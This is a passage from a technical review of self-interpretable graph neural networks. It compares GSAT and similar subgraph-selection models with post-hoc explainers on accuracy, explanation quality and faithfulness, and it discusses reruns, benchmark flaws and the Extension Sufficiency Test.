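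GSAT looks much better in a comparison that uses DIR's backbone instead. Miao and colleagues found that it improved on ordinary training by 14, 18 and 20 points at the three levels of $b$. IRM and V-REx, two general methods for learning relations that hold under shift, gained less than two points at each level. But Cai and colleagues obtained much lower scores for GSAT with the same type of backbone, which would reduce its gains to between 3 and 7 points.

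LRI provides a less artificial example. The models were trained on ActsTrack collisions with 10 particle tracks and tested on collisions with more. On collisions with 50 tracks, the opaque model scored 86.0 and LRI scored 90.0. This 4.0-point gain is larger than LRI's 1.1-point gain with EGNN on the ordinary ActsTrack test data. The result supports the idea that dropping irrelevant points helps when the amount of background changes, but it doesn't show that selection leaves accuracy intact when the training and test data are alike.

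Someone choosing a model can also choose its backbone, so a comparison between the best opaque model and the best selecting one is useful too. At $b = 0.5$, the best opaque model is PNA, at 68.2%, and the best selecting model is GMT-sam with PNA, at 72.0%. The gain is 3.8 points, compared with the 20.2 that GMT-sam adds to GIN. It is less than one point on MNIST-75sp and Graph-SST2, and 1.8 points on OGBG-MolHIV. These figures still favour selection slightly, because the best selecting model was chosen from more candidates.

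### Reruns by other teams

Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, compared GSAT with an ordinary GIN and with their own design, whose predictions split exactly into contributions from individual node features. They trained each model five times and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The table gives F1 in per cent. For data with edge features, the backbone is a version of GIN that can use them.

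| Data set | GIN | GSAT | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| MNIST-75sp | 86 | 89 | 93 |
| PATTERN | 69 | 43 | 69 |
| NCI1 | 80 | 78 | 72 |
| OGBG-MolHIV | 79 | 75 | 73 |

GSAT lost 4 points on OGBG-MolHIV, or about four standard errors. This is more worrying than the result of Miao and colleagues because Groß and colleagues split the molecules at random instead of reserving particular molecular frames for testing. Theirs is therefore one of the few direct measurements of the accuracy drop on real molecules without a distribution shift. On NCI1, which consists of compounds tested against lung cancer cells, GSAT's 2-point drop could be due to chance. B-cos lost 8 points on OGBG-MolHIV and 6 on NCI1.

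The largest accuracy drop, 26 points, is on PATTERN, where the task is to classify individual nodes in dense random graphs. A node's class probably depends on how many connections it has to various parts of the graph, so no small set of edges determines it. Randomly dropping edges would then make those counts noisier, and keeping only a few edges would have little benefit. Checking whether the task suits selection could have predicted this result.

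Groß and colleagues report that they could not reproduce GSAT's published accuracy on all data sets with the backbones they used. This is a reason to treat the published figures with caution, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because the experiments differed in several ways. On MNIST-75sp, Groß and colleagues removed edges between distant patches, added a node feature and tested on 1,000 graphs instead of 10,000. Their ordinary GIN also scored much lower than that of Miao and colleagues, so GSAT cannot be the only reason for the lower scores. On OGBG-MolHIV, the teams used different splits and different measures, so an F1 of 75 and a ROC AUC of 76.5 cannot be compared.

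Tuning was also unequal. Groß and colleagues used GSAT's default settings for the selector, although the best penalty may depend on the backbone and the data. Their F1 scores for the ordinary GIN on MNIST-75sp are also inconsistent. The score is 86 in the comparison of predictions but 89 or 90 in the comparison of explanations, where GSAT scores 89. GSAT's apparent gain of 3 points may therefore not be real. The discrepancy is hard to resolve because they have not released their code.

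An earlier rerun of GSAT found almost no loss of accuracy on average. Deng and Shen (2024), in *Self-Interpretable Graph Learning with Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, classified single nodes in six large graphs, such as papers in a citation network, where selection means choosing edges from each node's neighbourhood. They used two standard backbones, GCN and GAT, and ran each model five times. Across the twelve comparisons, GSAT's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.1, averaging a loss of 0.1.

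CAL, which uses attention to pick out the parts of a graph that cause the label, did much worse, with an average loss of 4.6 points. Deng and Shen write in their introduction that existing self-interpretable methods are up to 15.2% less accurate than the original GNNs. That figure matches CAL's worst result, a fall from 92.3% to 78.2% on a network of physicists. It isn't a general estimate of the accuracy loss, since GSAT lost only 0.4 points on the same data with the same backbone.

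Deng and Shen also reduced the number of labelled nodes in Pubmed, one of the citation networks. GSAT fell behind the opaque models as labels became scarcer, although in theory restricting a model should help most when there is little training data. This is probably because the selector also has to learn from the labels, and very few labels are not enough for it to learn which edges matter. Deng and Shen's own selecting model, SUNNY-GNN, stayed close to the opaque models. It trains on extra versions of each explanation, with some edges added or removed. With the full set of labels, it was about one point more accurate than the opaque models on average.

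### Scores copied from other papers

Some recent claims that selection improves accuracy rest on weaker comparisons. Huang and Kasai, in *Self-Interpretable Subgraph Neural Network with Deep Reinforcement Walk Exploration* (2026), present a model that selects nodes by walking through the graph. They report 97.3% accuracy on MUTAG, a small set of molecules, compared with 89.4% for GIN. But they took GIN's score from earlier work instead of training GIN themselves.

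*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) reports 81.5% accuracy for GIN on MUTAG. The two published scores for the opaque model differ by 7.9 points, the same as the claimed improvement. Their standard deviations are large, at 5.6 and 9.8 points, as is common in datasets with so few molecules.

Huang and Kasai also report the highest validation accuracy their model reached in each of ten data splits, not its accuracy on separate test graphs. The validation accuracies in their illustration, 84.21% and 94.74%, correspond to 16 and 18 correct out of 19, so a single molecule changes the score by more than five points. A model that is right 90% of the time would label all 19 correctly in 14% of attempts. If ten epochs were ten independent attempts, it would have a 77% chance of at least one perfect score. Successive epochs give similar results, so the real effect is smaller,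 but picking the best epoch still inflates the reported accuracy.

### Running the comparison on new data

Training the opaque backbone afresh, with the same code and data splits as the selecting model, avoids most of these problems. The search over settings should be equally large for both. Three further controls help to identify the source of any gain:

- An opaque model with as many layers as the selector and the predictor have together shows whether greater reach explains the gain.
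- An opaque model that drops 30% of the edges at random during training shows whether the noise alone helps, without any learned selection.
- If the selecting model starts from a trained GNN, an opaque model that continues training for the same number of epochs shows whether the extra training is responsible.

If the model will face shifted data, it is best to hold back two test sets, one drawn at random from the same source as the training graphs and one that contains the shift. A selecting model that gains accuracy on the shifted set and loses it on the random one may still be the right choice, but only if the shift is likely to occur in use.

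The number of runs needed depends on the smallest drop in accuracy worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about $16s^2/\delta^2$ runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. On OGBG-MolHIV with GIN, $s$ is about 1.4, so detecting a one-point drop takes about 31 runs of each model. On MNIST-75sp with GIN, the scores vary so little that five runs are enough to detect a drop of half a point.

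It also helps to decide how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable in exchange for an explanation before seeing the results, and then to check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. For GSAT with GIN on OGBG-MolHIV, the interval extends to a drop of 1.5 points of ROC AUC. That is within a two-point limit, but a one-point limit would require more runs.

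## Comparing with an explainer applied to an opaque model

Applying a post-hoc explainer to an opaque model loses no accuracy because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged, even on a task like PATTERN, where GSAT lost 26 points. Whether this is a good alternative depends on the explanations. Miao and colleagues compared GSAT with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask, and found that the three explainers gave worse and much less consistent explanations than GSAT. The gap is partly due to real weaknesses in the explainers and partly due to how Miao and colleagues scored them.

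### How the explainers find a mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the small subgraph that is most informative about the GNN's prediction $\hat{Y}$. They maximise

$$I(\hat{Y};G_S) = H(\hat{Y}) - H(\hat{Y} \mid G = G_S)$$

This objective resembles the first term of the graph information bottleneck, but it uses the GNN's prediction instead of the true label. The GNN does not change, so $H(\hat{Y})$ is constant, and the task is to find a subgraph that makes the GNN's prediction as certain as possible.

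GNNExplainer gives each edge an adjustable weight $w_e$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the edge's messages by it, and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log P_\Phi(\hat{y} \mid G_w) + \lambda_1 \sum_e w_e + \lambda_2 \sum_e H(w_e)$$

Here $G_w$ is the weighted graph, $\hat{y}$ is the label that the GNN originally predicted, and $\Phi$ denotes the GNN's own weights, which stay frozen. The second term favours small explanations. The third term is the entropy of a yes-or-no draw with probability $w_e$, which pushes each edge weight towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the low-weighted edges. The search starts again for every graph.

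The weighted graph replaces an average over many subgraphs, the shortcut that Chen and colleagues criticised in selecting models. Ying and colleagues justify it with an inequality that holds only if the loss is a convex function of the edge weights. They acknowledge that the loss isn't convex, but report that the search usually finds good explanations.

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce the masks for all graphs. For each edge, this network takes the vectors that the frozen GNN has computed for the two end nodes and returns a score. The score determines a random edge weight through the same smooth formula that GSAT uses. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the GNN's predictions for the original graph and for the sampled graph $\hat{G}_S$,

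$$-\sum_c P_\Phi(c \mid G)\,\log P_\Phi(c \mid \hat{G}_S)$$

plus penalties on size and entropy like those of GNNExplainer. Once trained, PGExplainer needs only one pass to explain a new graph, and Luo and colleagues measured it as up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

PGExplainer therefore chooses edges in nearly the same way as GSAT, and *GInX-Eval* (2023) classifies both as "generative" explainers. Unlike PGExplainer, GSAT trains the GNN along with the selector, learns from the true labels instead of an existing model's predictions, and has a penalty that does not reward small subgraphs.

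GraphMask, from Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, makes a separate decision about each edge in each layer. A small network returns a gate $z$ between 0 and 1, and the edge's message $m$ becomes

$$\tilde{m} = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

where $b$ is a learned vector for that layer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues replace messages instead of deleting them because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of the messages disappear. Training looks for the smallest number of open gates that keeps the prediction within a tolerance $\gamma$ of the original:

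$$\min \sum_k \sum_e \mathbf{1}[z_e^{(k)} \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\left(f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)\right) \le \gamma$$

The gates can close completely, blocking all of the original message. In a GNN for answering questions about several documents, one type of edge made up 73.5% of all edges, but GraphMask kept edges of that type only in the first of three layers. GNNExplainer and GSAT cannot show such differences between layers because they use one weight per edge for all layers.

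Schlichtkrull and colleagues also showed that searching separately for each graph can miss relevant edges. Their task was to say whether a star-shaped graph has more edges of one given colour than of another. A model that always answers correctly must count both colours, so the right explanation includes every edge of either colour. GNNExplainer selected only relevant edges, but it found just 17% of them. It tended to keep a single edge of the more frequent colour, since that was enough for the GNN to return the same answer.

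Searching for an explanation separately for each graph can lead to what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. The search starts from a known prediction and finds a smaller basis for it than the one the GNN used. Their method, GraphMask, instead trains one network to select edges across all graphs. It found all the relevant edges, and 99% of the edges it selected were relevant. When they optimised its gates separately for each graph, it found only 26% of the relevant edges. The shared network helps because it selects edges at each layer from the information available there, without access to the final prediction.

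GSAT's training loss favours a similarly incomplete explanation in the majority task.

### The case against a frozen predictor

Miao and colleagues object to explainers in general, not just to those that search graph by graph. The GNN was trained on whole graphs, but the explainer feeds it subgraphs, which can look very different. The GNN may therefore misclassify a masked graph even when it contains the motif that determines the label, which can lead the explainer to reject the right subgraph. GSAT avoids this because its predictor learns from randomly weakened graphs throughout training.

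More recent measurements support the objection. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *NICE* that masking an edge also shrinks the total signal that passes through the GNN. That reduction alone may change the prediction. For example, if a graph has 26 edges with equally strong messages and the mask keeps only the six in the motif, the average squared length of the messages in the first layer falls to 23% of its normal value.

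They tested this by masking every edge except those in the known explanation, so a poor choice of edges could not be the cause. On Rings-Count, a set of molecules, the original prediction weakened by 0.57 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.59 when they kept random edges instead. With so small a difference, an explainer that relied on the frozen GNN's response would have had little to learn from. On a second data set the figures were 0.36 and 0.48, a clearer difference but still small compared with the variation between graphs.

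Training the explainer for longer can reduce the loss, but Miao and colleagues argue that this leads to overfitting, because the explainer can find edges that happen to produce the right output on the training graphs but have no real relation to the label. They also expect the result to depend on which GNN the explainer starts from, because ordinary training doesn't favour GNNs that perform well on subgraphs.

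### Ten seeds on BA-2Motifs and Mutag

To test these predictions, Miao and colleagues ran every method with ten random seeds and gave the explainers a GNN with a different seed each time. All the GNNs reached about 100% accuracy on BA-2Motifs and about 90% on Mutag.

On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's training loss stayed high and its explanations were poor, which is consistent with a failed search. On Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first five to ten epochs, while their loss was still high. As the loss then fell, the explanations became much worse. Miao and colleagues suggest this is why the original papers recommend only a few epochs of training. A user with real data has no known explanation to compare against, so they cannot tell when to stop training.

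Overfitting may have caused the decline. But the explainer might also have become better at finding what the GNN used, if that was something other than the −NO₂ and −NH₂ groups that count as correct. The training loss doesn't show which happened, but the loss on graphs outside the explainer's training set could, because it would rise under overfitting and keep falling otherwise.

The table gives the explanation AUC with a GIN backbone, as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

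| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif 0.5 | Spurious-Motif 0.7 | Spurious-Motif 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 59.0 ± 2.0 | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 62.3 ± 3.6 | 58.9 ± 1.9 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 69.3 ± 4.3 | 69.5 ± 5.6 | 72.3 ± 9.2 | 72.3 ± 2.9 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 | 73.1 ± 6.4 | 72.1 ± 5.6 | 73.1 ± 4.9 | 66.7 ± 7.0 |
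| GSAT, from scratch | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 1.0 | 78.5 ± 3.1 | 74.1 ± 5.3 | 72.0 ± 4.4 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 97.4 ± 1.8 | 97.8 ± 0.9 | 83.7 ± 1.5 | 85.6 ± 2.6 | 85.6 ± 1.9 | 83.6 ± 2.6 |

GSAT's lead is largest on Mutag, where it scored 99.6 and no explainer averaged more than 62.2. PGExplainer's scores there had a standard deviation of 17.1, so a single run could easily do worse than guessing.

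GSAT's lead on Spurious-Motif is much smaller when it trains from scratch. At $b = 0.7$ the lead could be due to chance, and at $b = 0.9$ PGExplainer scored 72.3 and GSAT 72.0. The fine-tuned version of GSAT is a closer comparison because it starts from a trained GNN, as the explainers do, but lets the GNN's weights change. It scored 83.6 at $b = 0.9$, about 11 points more than PGExplainer. This fits the argument against freezing the GNN's weights, although the two methods also use different penalties.

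A method with an AUC in the 70s can still show the user many edges outside the motif. Using the backbone from DIR, Miao and colleagues measured what share of the five top-ranked edges belonged to the motif. The share was 42–52% for GSAT, depending on $b$, and 7–20% for GNNExplainer. Picking edges at random would give roughly 5%.

### How much depends on the GNN

Luo and colleagues had reported much higher scores for PGExplainer, 92.6 on BA-2Motifs and 87.3 on Mutag. Miao and colleagues, who used whichever GNN each seed produced, attribute the difference to the earlier paper's use of a selected pre-trained model. GSAT still scores higher than those figures, but its lead on Mutag shrinks from 39 points to 12.

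The figure of 87.3 is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean that Miao and colleagues measured, which is almost exactly the expected result for the best of ten draws from a normal distribution. Luo and colleagues averaged over ten repetitions, however, so this match doesn't show that they reported their best run. The figure is more likely high because all ten repetitions explained the same GNN, and PGExplainer happened to work well on it.

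The results of Luo, Yin and colleagues support the same conclusion. They appear to have trained a single GIN on Mutag and run each explainer on it with five seeds. PGExplainer's AUC varied by only 0.2 points, so most of the variation in the ten-seed experiment probably came from the GNNs rather than the explainer's own randomness.

This matters little to someone who has to explain one particular GNN, because every run would give nearly the same answer. It is more serious for someone who wants to learn which groups make molecules mutagenic, since they would get different answers from equally accurate GNNs and could not tell which to believe.

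### When the expected motif is the wrong answer

Explanation AUC can also penalise an explainer for correctly finding that the GNN used something other than the marked edges. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made this criticism in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021).

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises one of their examples, which concerns bias terms, the constants that a neural network adds to its outputs. A GNN trained on BA-2Motifs could learn to detect the house and use a constant to predict "cycle" whenever it finds no house. It would be right every time, but it would not use the cycle to make the prediction. An explainer that failed to highlight the cycle would therefore get a low AUC for a correct explanation.

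A GNN that predicts badly causes a similar problem, particularly on Spurious-Motif. At $b = 0.9$ the opaque GIN classified only 39% of the test graphs correctly, so it evidently made little successful use of the motif. An explainer that ranked the base above the motif might have described this GNN accurately. PGExplainer's score of 72.3 therefore doesn't clearly reflect a better explanation than GNNExplainer's 58.9, and neither score can show that GSAT explains a model better.

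Even on Mutag the marked edges are debatable. Luo and colleagues cite chemical research showing that carbon rings with −NH₂ or −NO₂ attached are mutagenic, but they count only the attached groups as the explanation because the rings occur in both classes of molecule. When GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and part of a nitro group, they treated the rings as a mistake. But a GNN could well respond to the combination of ring and group, in which case the rings would belong in the explanation. Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* describes the general problem that several rationales can lead to the same label, and the marked explanation may be only one of them.

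Some benchmarks are also too easy. According to *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), trivial methods such as picking random nodes or edges can recover the marked explanation in some data sets. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which compared ten explainers on eight GNN architectures, recommends checking synthetic benchmarks for shortcuts.

Known explanations are still useful. Faber and colleagues kept the approach and designed three better benchmarks. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that on three data sets, including a version of Mutag, explainers that agreed better with the marked motif also tended to do better on tests of whether the selected edges were necessary and sufficient for the GNN's prediction. Agreement with the motif is reasonable evidence when the GNN is accurate and has no easier way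 to predict the label. The GNNs were accurate on BA-2Motifs and Mutag, so GSAT's large lead there is more informative than its results on Spurious-Motif.

The same criticism applies to GSAT's 99.6 on Mutag, since a selector can find the marked groups without the predictor relying on them.

The comparison also mixes two questions, one about the model and one about the data. An explainer is for finding out why a given model made a prediction, including when the model relies on something it shouldn't. Miao and colleagues wanted to know which part of a graph indicates the label. They treat the explainers' objective as a poor approximation to the graph information bottleneck, and for their purpose it is. But a regulator checking whether a toxicity model relies on a laboratory artefact needs the GNN to stay frozen, since retraining might remove the fault the check was meant to find.

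Hindsight bias and the disturbance from masking are problems for either purpose. They can make an explainer wrong about the GNN itself.

### Explainers and evaluations from 2026

Luo, Yin and colleagues designed their explainer, NICE, to avoid the loss of signal from masking. Instead of shrinking a message, it mixes it with a random vector of the same length:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

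At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise, but its expected squared length is the same for every $\rho$. NICE first searches for the smallest amount of restoration that brings back the original prediction. It then scores each edge by how much restoring that edge contributed.

On Rings-Count, this kind of noise weakened the prediction by only 0.02 when the known explanation stayed intact, compared with 0.57 under masking. When random edges stayed intact instead, the noise weakened the prediction by 0.04. The noise disturbs the GNN less than masking does, but these averages do not show that the GNN's response separates right edges from wrong ones any better.

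The explanations themselves are better evidence. Luo, Yin and colleagues took each method's top 30% of edges and measured the F1 score against the marked edges. NICE beat nine other methods on seven of eight data sets, scoring 2 to 11 points above the next best, and came second to GNNExplainer on the eighth. The comparison did not include GSAT. NICE's AUC of 87.1 on Mutag is not comparable with GSAT's 99.6, because it appears to measure the 30% selection rather than the full ranking. About an eighth of Mutag's edges are marked, so more than half of any such selection must be unmarked, and a perfect explainer would score only about 90.

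SeeExplainer addresses a different weakness. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that the bonds of a nitro group have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. SeeExplainer divides the graph into small connected groups, removes each one in turn and keeps those whose removal lowers the GNN's output by more than removing a single edge does on average. It needs no training, so it can't overfit and has no random seed.

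In the reported experiments, SeeExplainer's subgraphs preserve the GNN's prediction far better than those of six other explainers. But the other explainers had to meet fixed limits on subgraph size, while SeeExplainer has no preset limit and determines how much to keep. A larger subgraph usually preserves the prediction better, so part of the advantage may come from size.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a way to score explanations without marked edges. They use an explainer's output to train a new GNN, adding a penalty whenever the prediction is sensitive to nodes that the explainer considers irrelevant. They then test the new GNN on shifted data, such as heavier molecules than those in the training set. The explanation-generalisation score is the relative improvement over an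 ordinary GNN:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{guided} - \text{ordinary}}{\text{ordinary}} \times 100\%$$

If guidance raises balanced accuracy from 70% to 77%, the score is 10%. The idea is that a subgraph that determines the label should remain a good guide when other features of the data change.

The researchers trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular data sets. With the known explanations as guidance and GAT as the backbone, all 32 scores in their main results were positive, ranging from 0.01% to 10.6%. However, they tested each model on three shifted sets and reported only the best result. If guidance had no effect, the best of three would still be positive seven times in eight. All 32 would rarely be positive by chance, but the scores are probably too high.

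Most of the eight post-hoc explainers improved generalisation on Mutag, but by much less than the known explanations did, and one made it worse on two of the four splits. On a synthetic task about triangles, many scored exactly zero because Zhang and colleagues reduce each explainer's output to one common pattern, which was often just a path of three nodes. That pattern occurs almost everywhere, so no node counted as irrelevant and the guidance had no effect. The backbone also mattered, since even the known explanations reduced GIN's accuracy on some splits of one molecular data set.

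This score also measures whether an explanation is right about the data. An explainer that correctly revealed a GNN's reliance on a spurious feature would guide the new GNN towards that feature and get a low score. The score is therefore a sensible test for a chemist looking for active groups, but a poor one for someone auditing a model. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) also avoids assuming a right answer, and evaluates the graph's structure and its node features separately.

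### Choosing between them

If a GNN is already in use and can't be changed, an explainer is the only option, since even fine-tuning with GSAT changes the model. An explainer is also the better choice when a fair comparison shows that selection lowers accuracy more than the user can accept. But if accuracy drops because the label depends on the whole graph, a small mask from an explainer will also be misleading.

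GNNExplainer suits a handful of graphs because it is simple and needs no training set. For thousands of graphs, a single network shared across them, such as PGExplainer or GraphMask, is much faster, and in the coloured-star experiment sharing also removed most of the hindsight bias. It is worth holding some graphs out of the explainer's training and stopping when its loss on them starts to rise.

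A selecting model makes more sense when the aim is to find a pattern in the data and there is no existing model to preserve. On the tasks where the marked explanation is most credible, GSAT found it more reliably than any of the three explainers did, and a well-chosen backbone usually kept the loss of accuracy small. If a good GNN already exists but can be modified, fine-tuning it with GSAT is a natural compromise.

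Someone who uses an explainer to learn about the data should apply it to several GNNs trained with different seeds. A group of atoms that stands out in only one GNN may reflect how that GNN happened to train, so planning a laboratory experiment around it would be risky.

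## Testing whether the model used the subgraph it shows

A post-hoc explainer can be wrong about the GNN it explains. Subgraph-selection models are supposed to avoid this by predicting only from the subgraph shown to the user. But information from the rest of the graph can still affect the predicted label, and an accurate model can show a subgraph that has no bearing on how it made the prediction.

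### How outside information reaches the label

The selector reads the whole graph before scoring it, and the predictor receives the scores along with the subgraph, so the scores can encode the label. If a selector gave one carbon atom a score of 1 in every toxic molecule and 0.7 in every other molecule, the predictor could get the label from that number alone. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about a graph model that predicts from scores on named concepts, since high scores on unrelated concepts could encode the label and keep accuracy high.

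Other leaks depend on the architecture. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, set out four conditions for keeping outside information away from the prediction:

- The predictor should start from the original node features. The selector's node vectors already contain information from neighbours, selected or not.
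- Everything outside the subgraph should have a score of exactly 0. A GSAT edge with a score of 0.7 still passes on most of its message.
- Pooling should cover only the selected nodes. GSAT drops edges but leaves the nodes in place, so their features still enter the pooled vector.
- Nodes should exchange messages only with their neighbours. Some GNNs add a virtual node joined to all the others, which spreads information across the whole graph.

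GSAT uses the original features but has neither exact zeros nor restricted pooling, and some versions of it use a virtual node.

Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, close more of these leaks in a model for controlling robots. The nodes are objects in a camera image, and the model removes unselected objects before any message passing. They point out that removing only edges, or removing nodes later, lets information from unselected nodes through. But the network that chooses the objects still has access to all of them, so its choice can carry information about the objects left out.

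### Sufficiency and necessity

Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph changes the model's output. They call it strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes the output, and strictly faithful if it is both. Nobody can try every change, so practical tests use a limited set.

| Test | What it does to the graph | What should happen to the prediction |
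|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Removes everything outside the explanation | Stays the same |
| RFid− | Removes random edges outside the explanation | Stays the same |
| Suf | Replaces everything outside with parts of another graph | Stays the same |
| Fid+ | Removes the explanation | Changes |
| RFid+ | Removes random edges from the explanation | Changes |
| Nec | Removes a set number of edges from the explanation | Changes |

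The top three tests estimate sufficiency and the bottom three estimate necessity. Counterfactual fidelity randomises the scores, which disturbs the explanation and the rest of the graph at the same time, so it fits neither group.

A larger explanation is more likely to be sufficient but less likely to be necessary, and the whole graph is always sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues also proved that if an ordinary GNN always maps different inputs to different vectors, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph. A small subgraph can be strictly faithful only if the model is built to ignore the rest of the graph.

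### A green node and a violet node

Azzolin et al. (2026) describe a model that always predicts the right label but gives useless explanations. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label is "yes" if the blue nodes outnumber the red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both unrelated to the label.

The selector counts the red and blue nodes. It returns the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red, and the green node otherwise. The predictor outputs "yes" for violet and "no" for green. For a graph with 30 blue and 20 red nodes, the user would see a violet node as the reason for the "yes", even though every "no" graph contains the same violet node. Azzolin and colleagues call this a degenerate explanation, one that signals the label to the predictor but is unrelated to how the model computed it.

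Their Theorem 1 generalizes the example. Suppose the graph fully determines the label, and every graph contains a designated node for each class. A selector can then return the node for the correct class, and a predictor can map that node to the class. Together they reach the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem assumes that the selector marks at least one node and scores every node either 1 or a fixed baseline, which is $r$ for GSAT.

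For GSAT, the cross-entropy is zero because the predictor is always right. The penalty is zero for each node that scores $r$ and $-\log r$ for each node that scores 1, or 0.36 nats when $r = 0.7$. Since at least one node must score 1, no permitted solution has a lower loss. An explanation that marked 50 red and blue nodes would have 50 times the penalty.

The proof assumes the predictor can compare the two nodes' scores directly, which slightly overstates what it can see. With binary draws at $r = 0.7$, the violet node would also be present in 70% of draws when green was the signal, and the predictor could not tell which node the selector had marked. GSAT's soft draws usually give the unmarked node a lower weight, so in practice the predictor can still read the signal.

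This can also happen in real graphs without a green and a violet node. A second theorem covers small subgraphs that need not appear in every graph. If each class has its own set of irrelevant patterns to choose from, none larger than the true motif, then selecting one of them gives a loss no higher than selecting the motif. Common atoms, background pixels and punctuation marks could all be such patterns.

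### Why the bottleneck does not rule this out

Theorem 4.1, GSAT's guarantee about spurious correlations, does not exclude such solutions. In the proof by Miao and colleagues, the bottleneck objective is highest when two penalties are zero, and the green-or-violet selector makes both zero.

The first, $I(G;Y \mid G_S)$, is zero because a green node means "no" and a violet node means "yes", so the whole graph adds no information about the label. The second, $I(G;G_S \mid Y)$, is zero because every "no" graph gets the same green node and every "yes" graph gets the same violet one, so the node adds no information about the graph beyond what the label gives.

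The degenerate explanation therefore maximizes the objective. If the labels are equally common, it carries one bit about the label and one bit about the graph, so it scores $1 - \beta$. An honest explanation would show all the red and blue nodes. If their counts came in 1,024 equally common combinations, it would also carry one bit about the label, but at least ten bits about the graph, so it would score at most $1 - 10\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the degenerate explanation scores 0.9 and the honest one scores no more than 0.

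This example even satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 4.1, with the selected node as $G_S^*$. Each graph contains that node, and the node and the label determine each other. The theorem does not require the choice of node to be independent of the rest of the graph, so its guarantee covers the degenerate explanation too.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Most of the usual tests can miss the green node. Fid− removes everything else, leaving no red or blue nodes. That counts as a tie, so the model still predicts "no", and the green node appears sufficient. Fid+ removes the green node, which leaves the predictor uncertain because it has no signal, so the node also appears necessary. Tests that remove only edges have no effect, because the label depends on node colours.

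Necessity tests are generally unsuited to detecting this fault. The predictor depends on the green node as a signal, so removing the node affects the prediction even if the node is irrelevant to the task.

Azzolin and colleagues proposed the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) to catch such cases. For an explanation $R$ of a graph $G$, and a model $f$ made up of the selector and the predictor, it is

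$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \,\subseteq\, G' \subseteq\, G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between two predictions. In words, the test keeps the explanation, removes any combination of the other nodes and edges, runs the whole model again and records the largest change. A sufficient explanation should hold the prediction steady throughout.

There are too many combinations to try, so the practical version draws 50 at random. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same for the remaining edges. It rejects the explanation if any of the 50 graphs gets a different label or, with two classes, a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

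If a model counts colours perfectly and a graph has 40 red and 30 blue nodes, blue would outnumber red in about 9% of the draws, so 50 draws would almost certainly expose the green node. With 60 red and 30 blue nodes, 50 draws would have only about a 3% chance of exposing it. EST can therefore reject far fewer explanations than are insufficient, and Azzolin and colleagues found that the share it rejected kept rising as they increased the number of draws.

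EST can also reject a sound explanation. A graph that has lost half its nodes may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accepted this risk because they considered it worse to approve a misleading explanation. To see how often it happens, they trained models to show subgraphs known to be sufficient, such as all the blue nodes in a "yes" graph. EST rejected 1% of these explanations on the colour task and 1–7% on MNIST-75sp. Suf rejected 35–93% across the two tasks, so a rejection by Suf is weak evidence against an explanation. Models without this training might change their predictions more often when given half-empty graphs.

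The test cannot detect redundancy. If the explanation is the whole graph, there is nothing left to remove, so EST is always zero. The test also only removes parts of the graph, so it can miss nodes that the selector used but did not show. If a selector counts all the nodes in a graph with three red and two blue, but shows only two red ones as its explanation, the explanation passes because no removal of the others can leave more blue nodes than red.

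### What ordinary training produces

By Theorem 1, degenerate solutions exist, but training might never reach them. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their normal losses on four data sets. One of these, SST2P, is Graph-SST2 with exactly one comma and one full stop in every sentence, so neither is a clue to the sentiment. For SMGNN and DIR, they mostly chose settings that favour small explanations.

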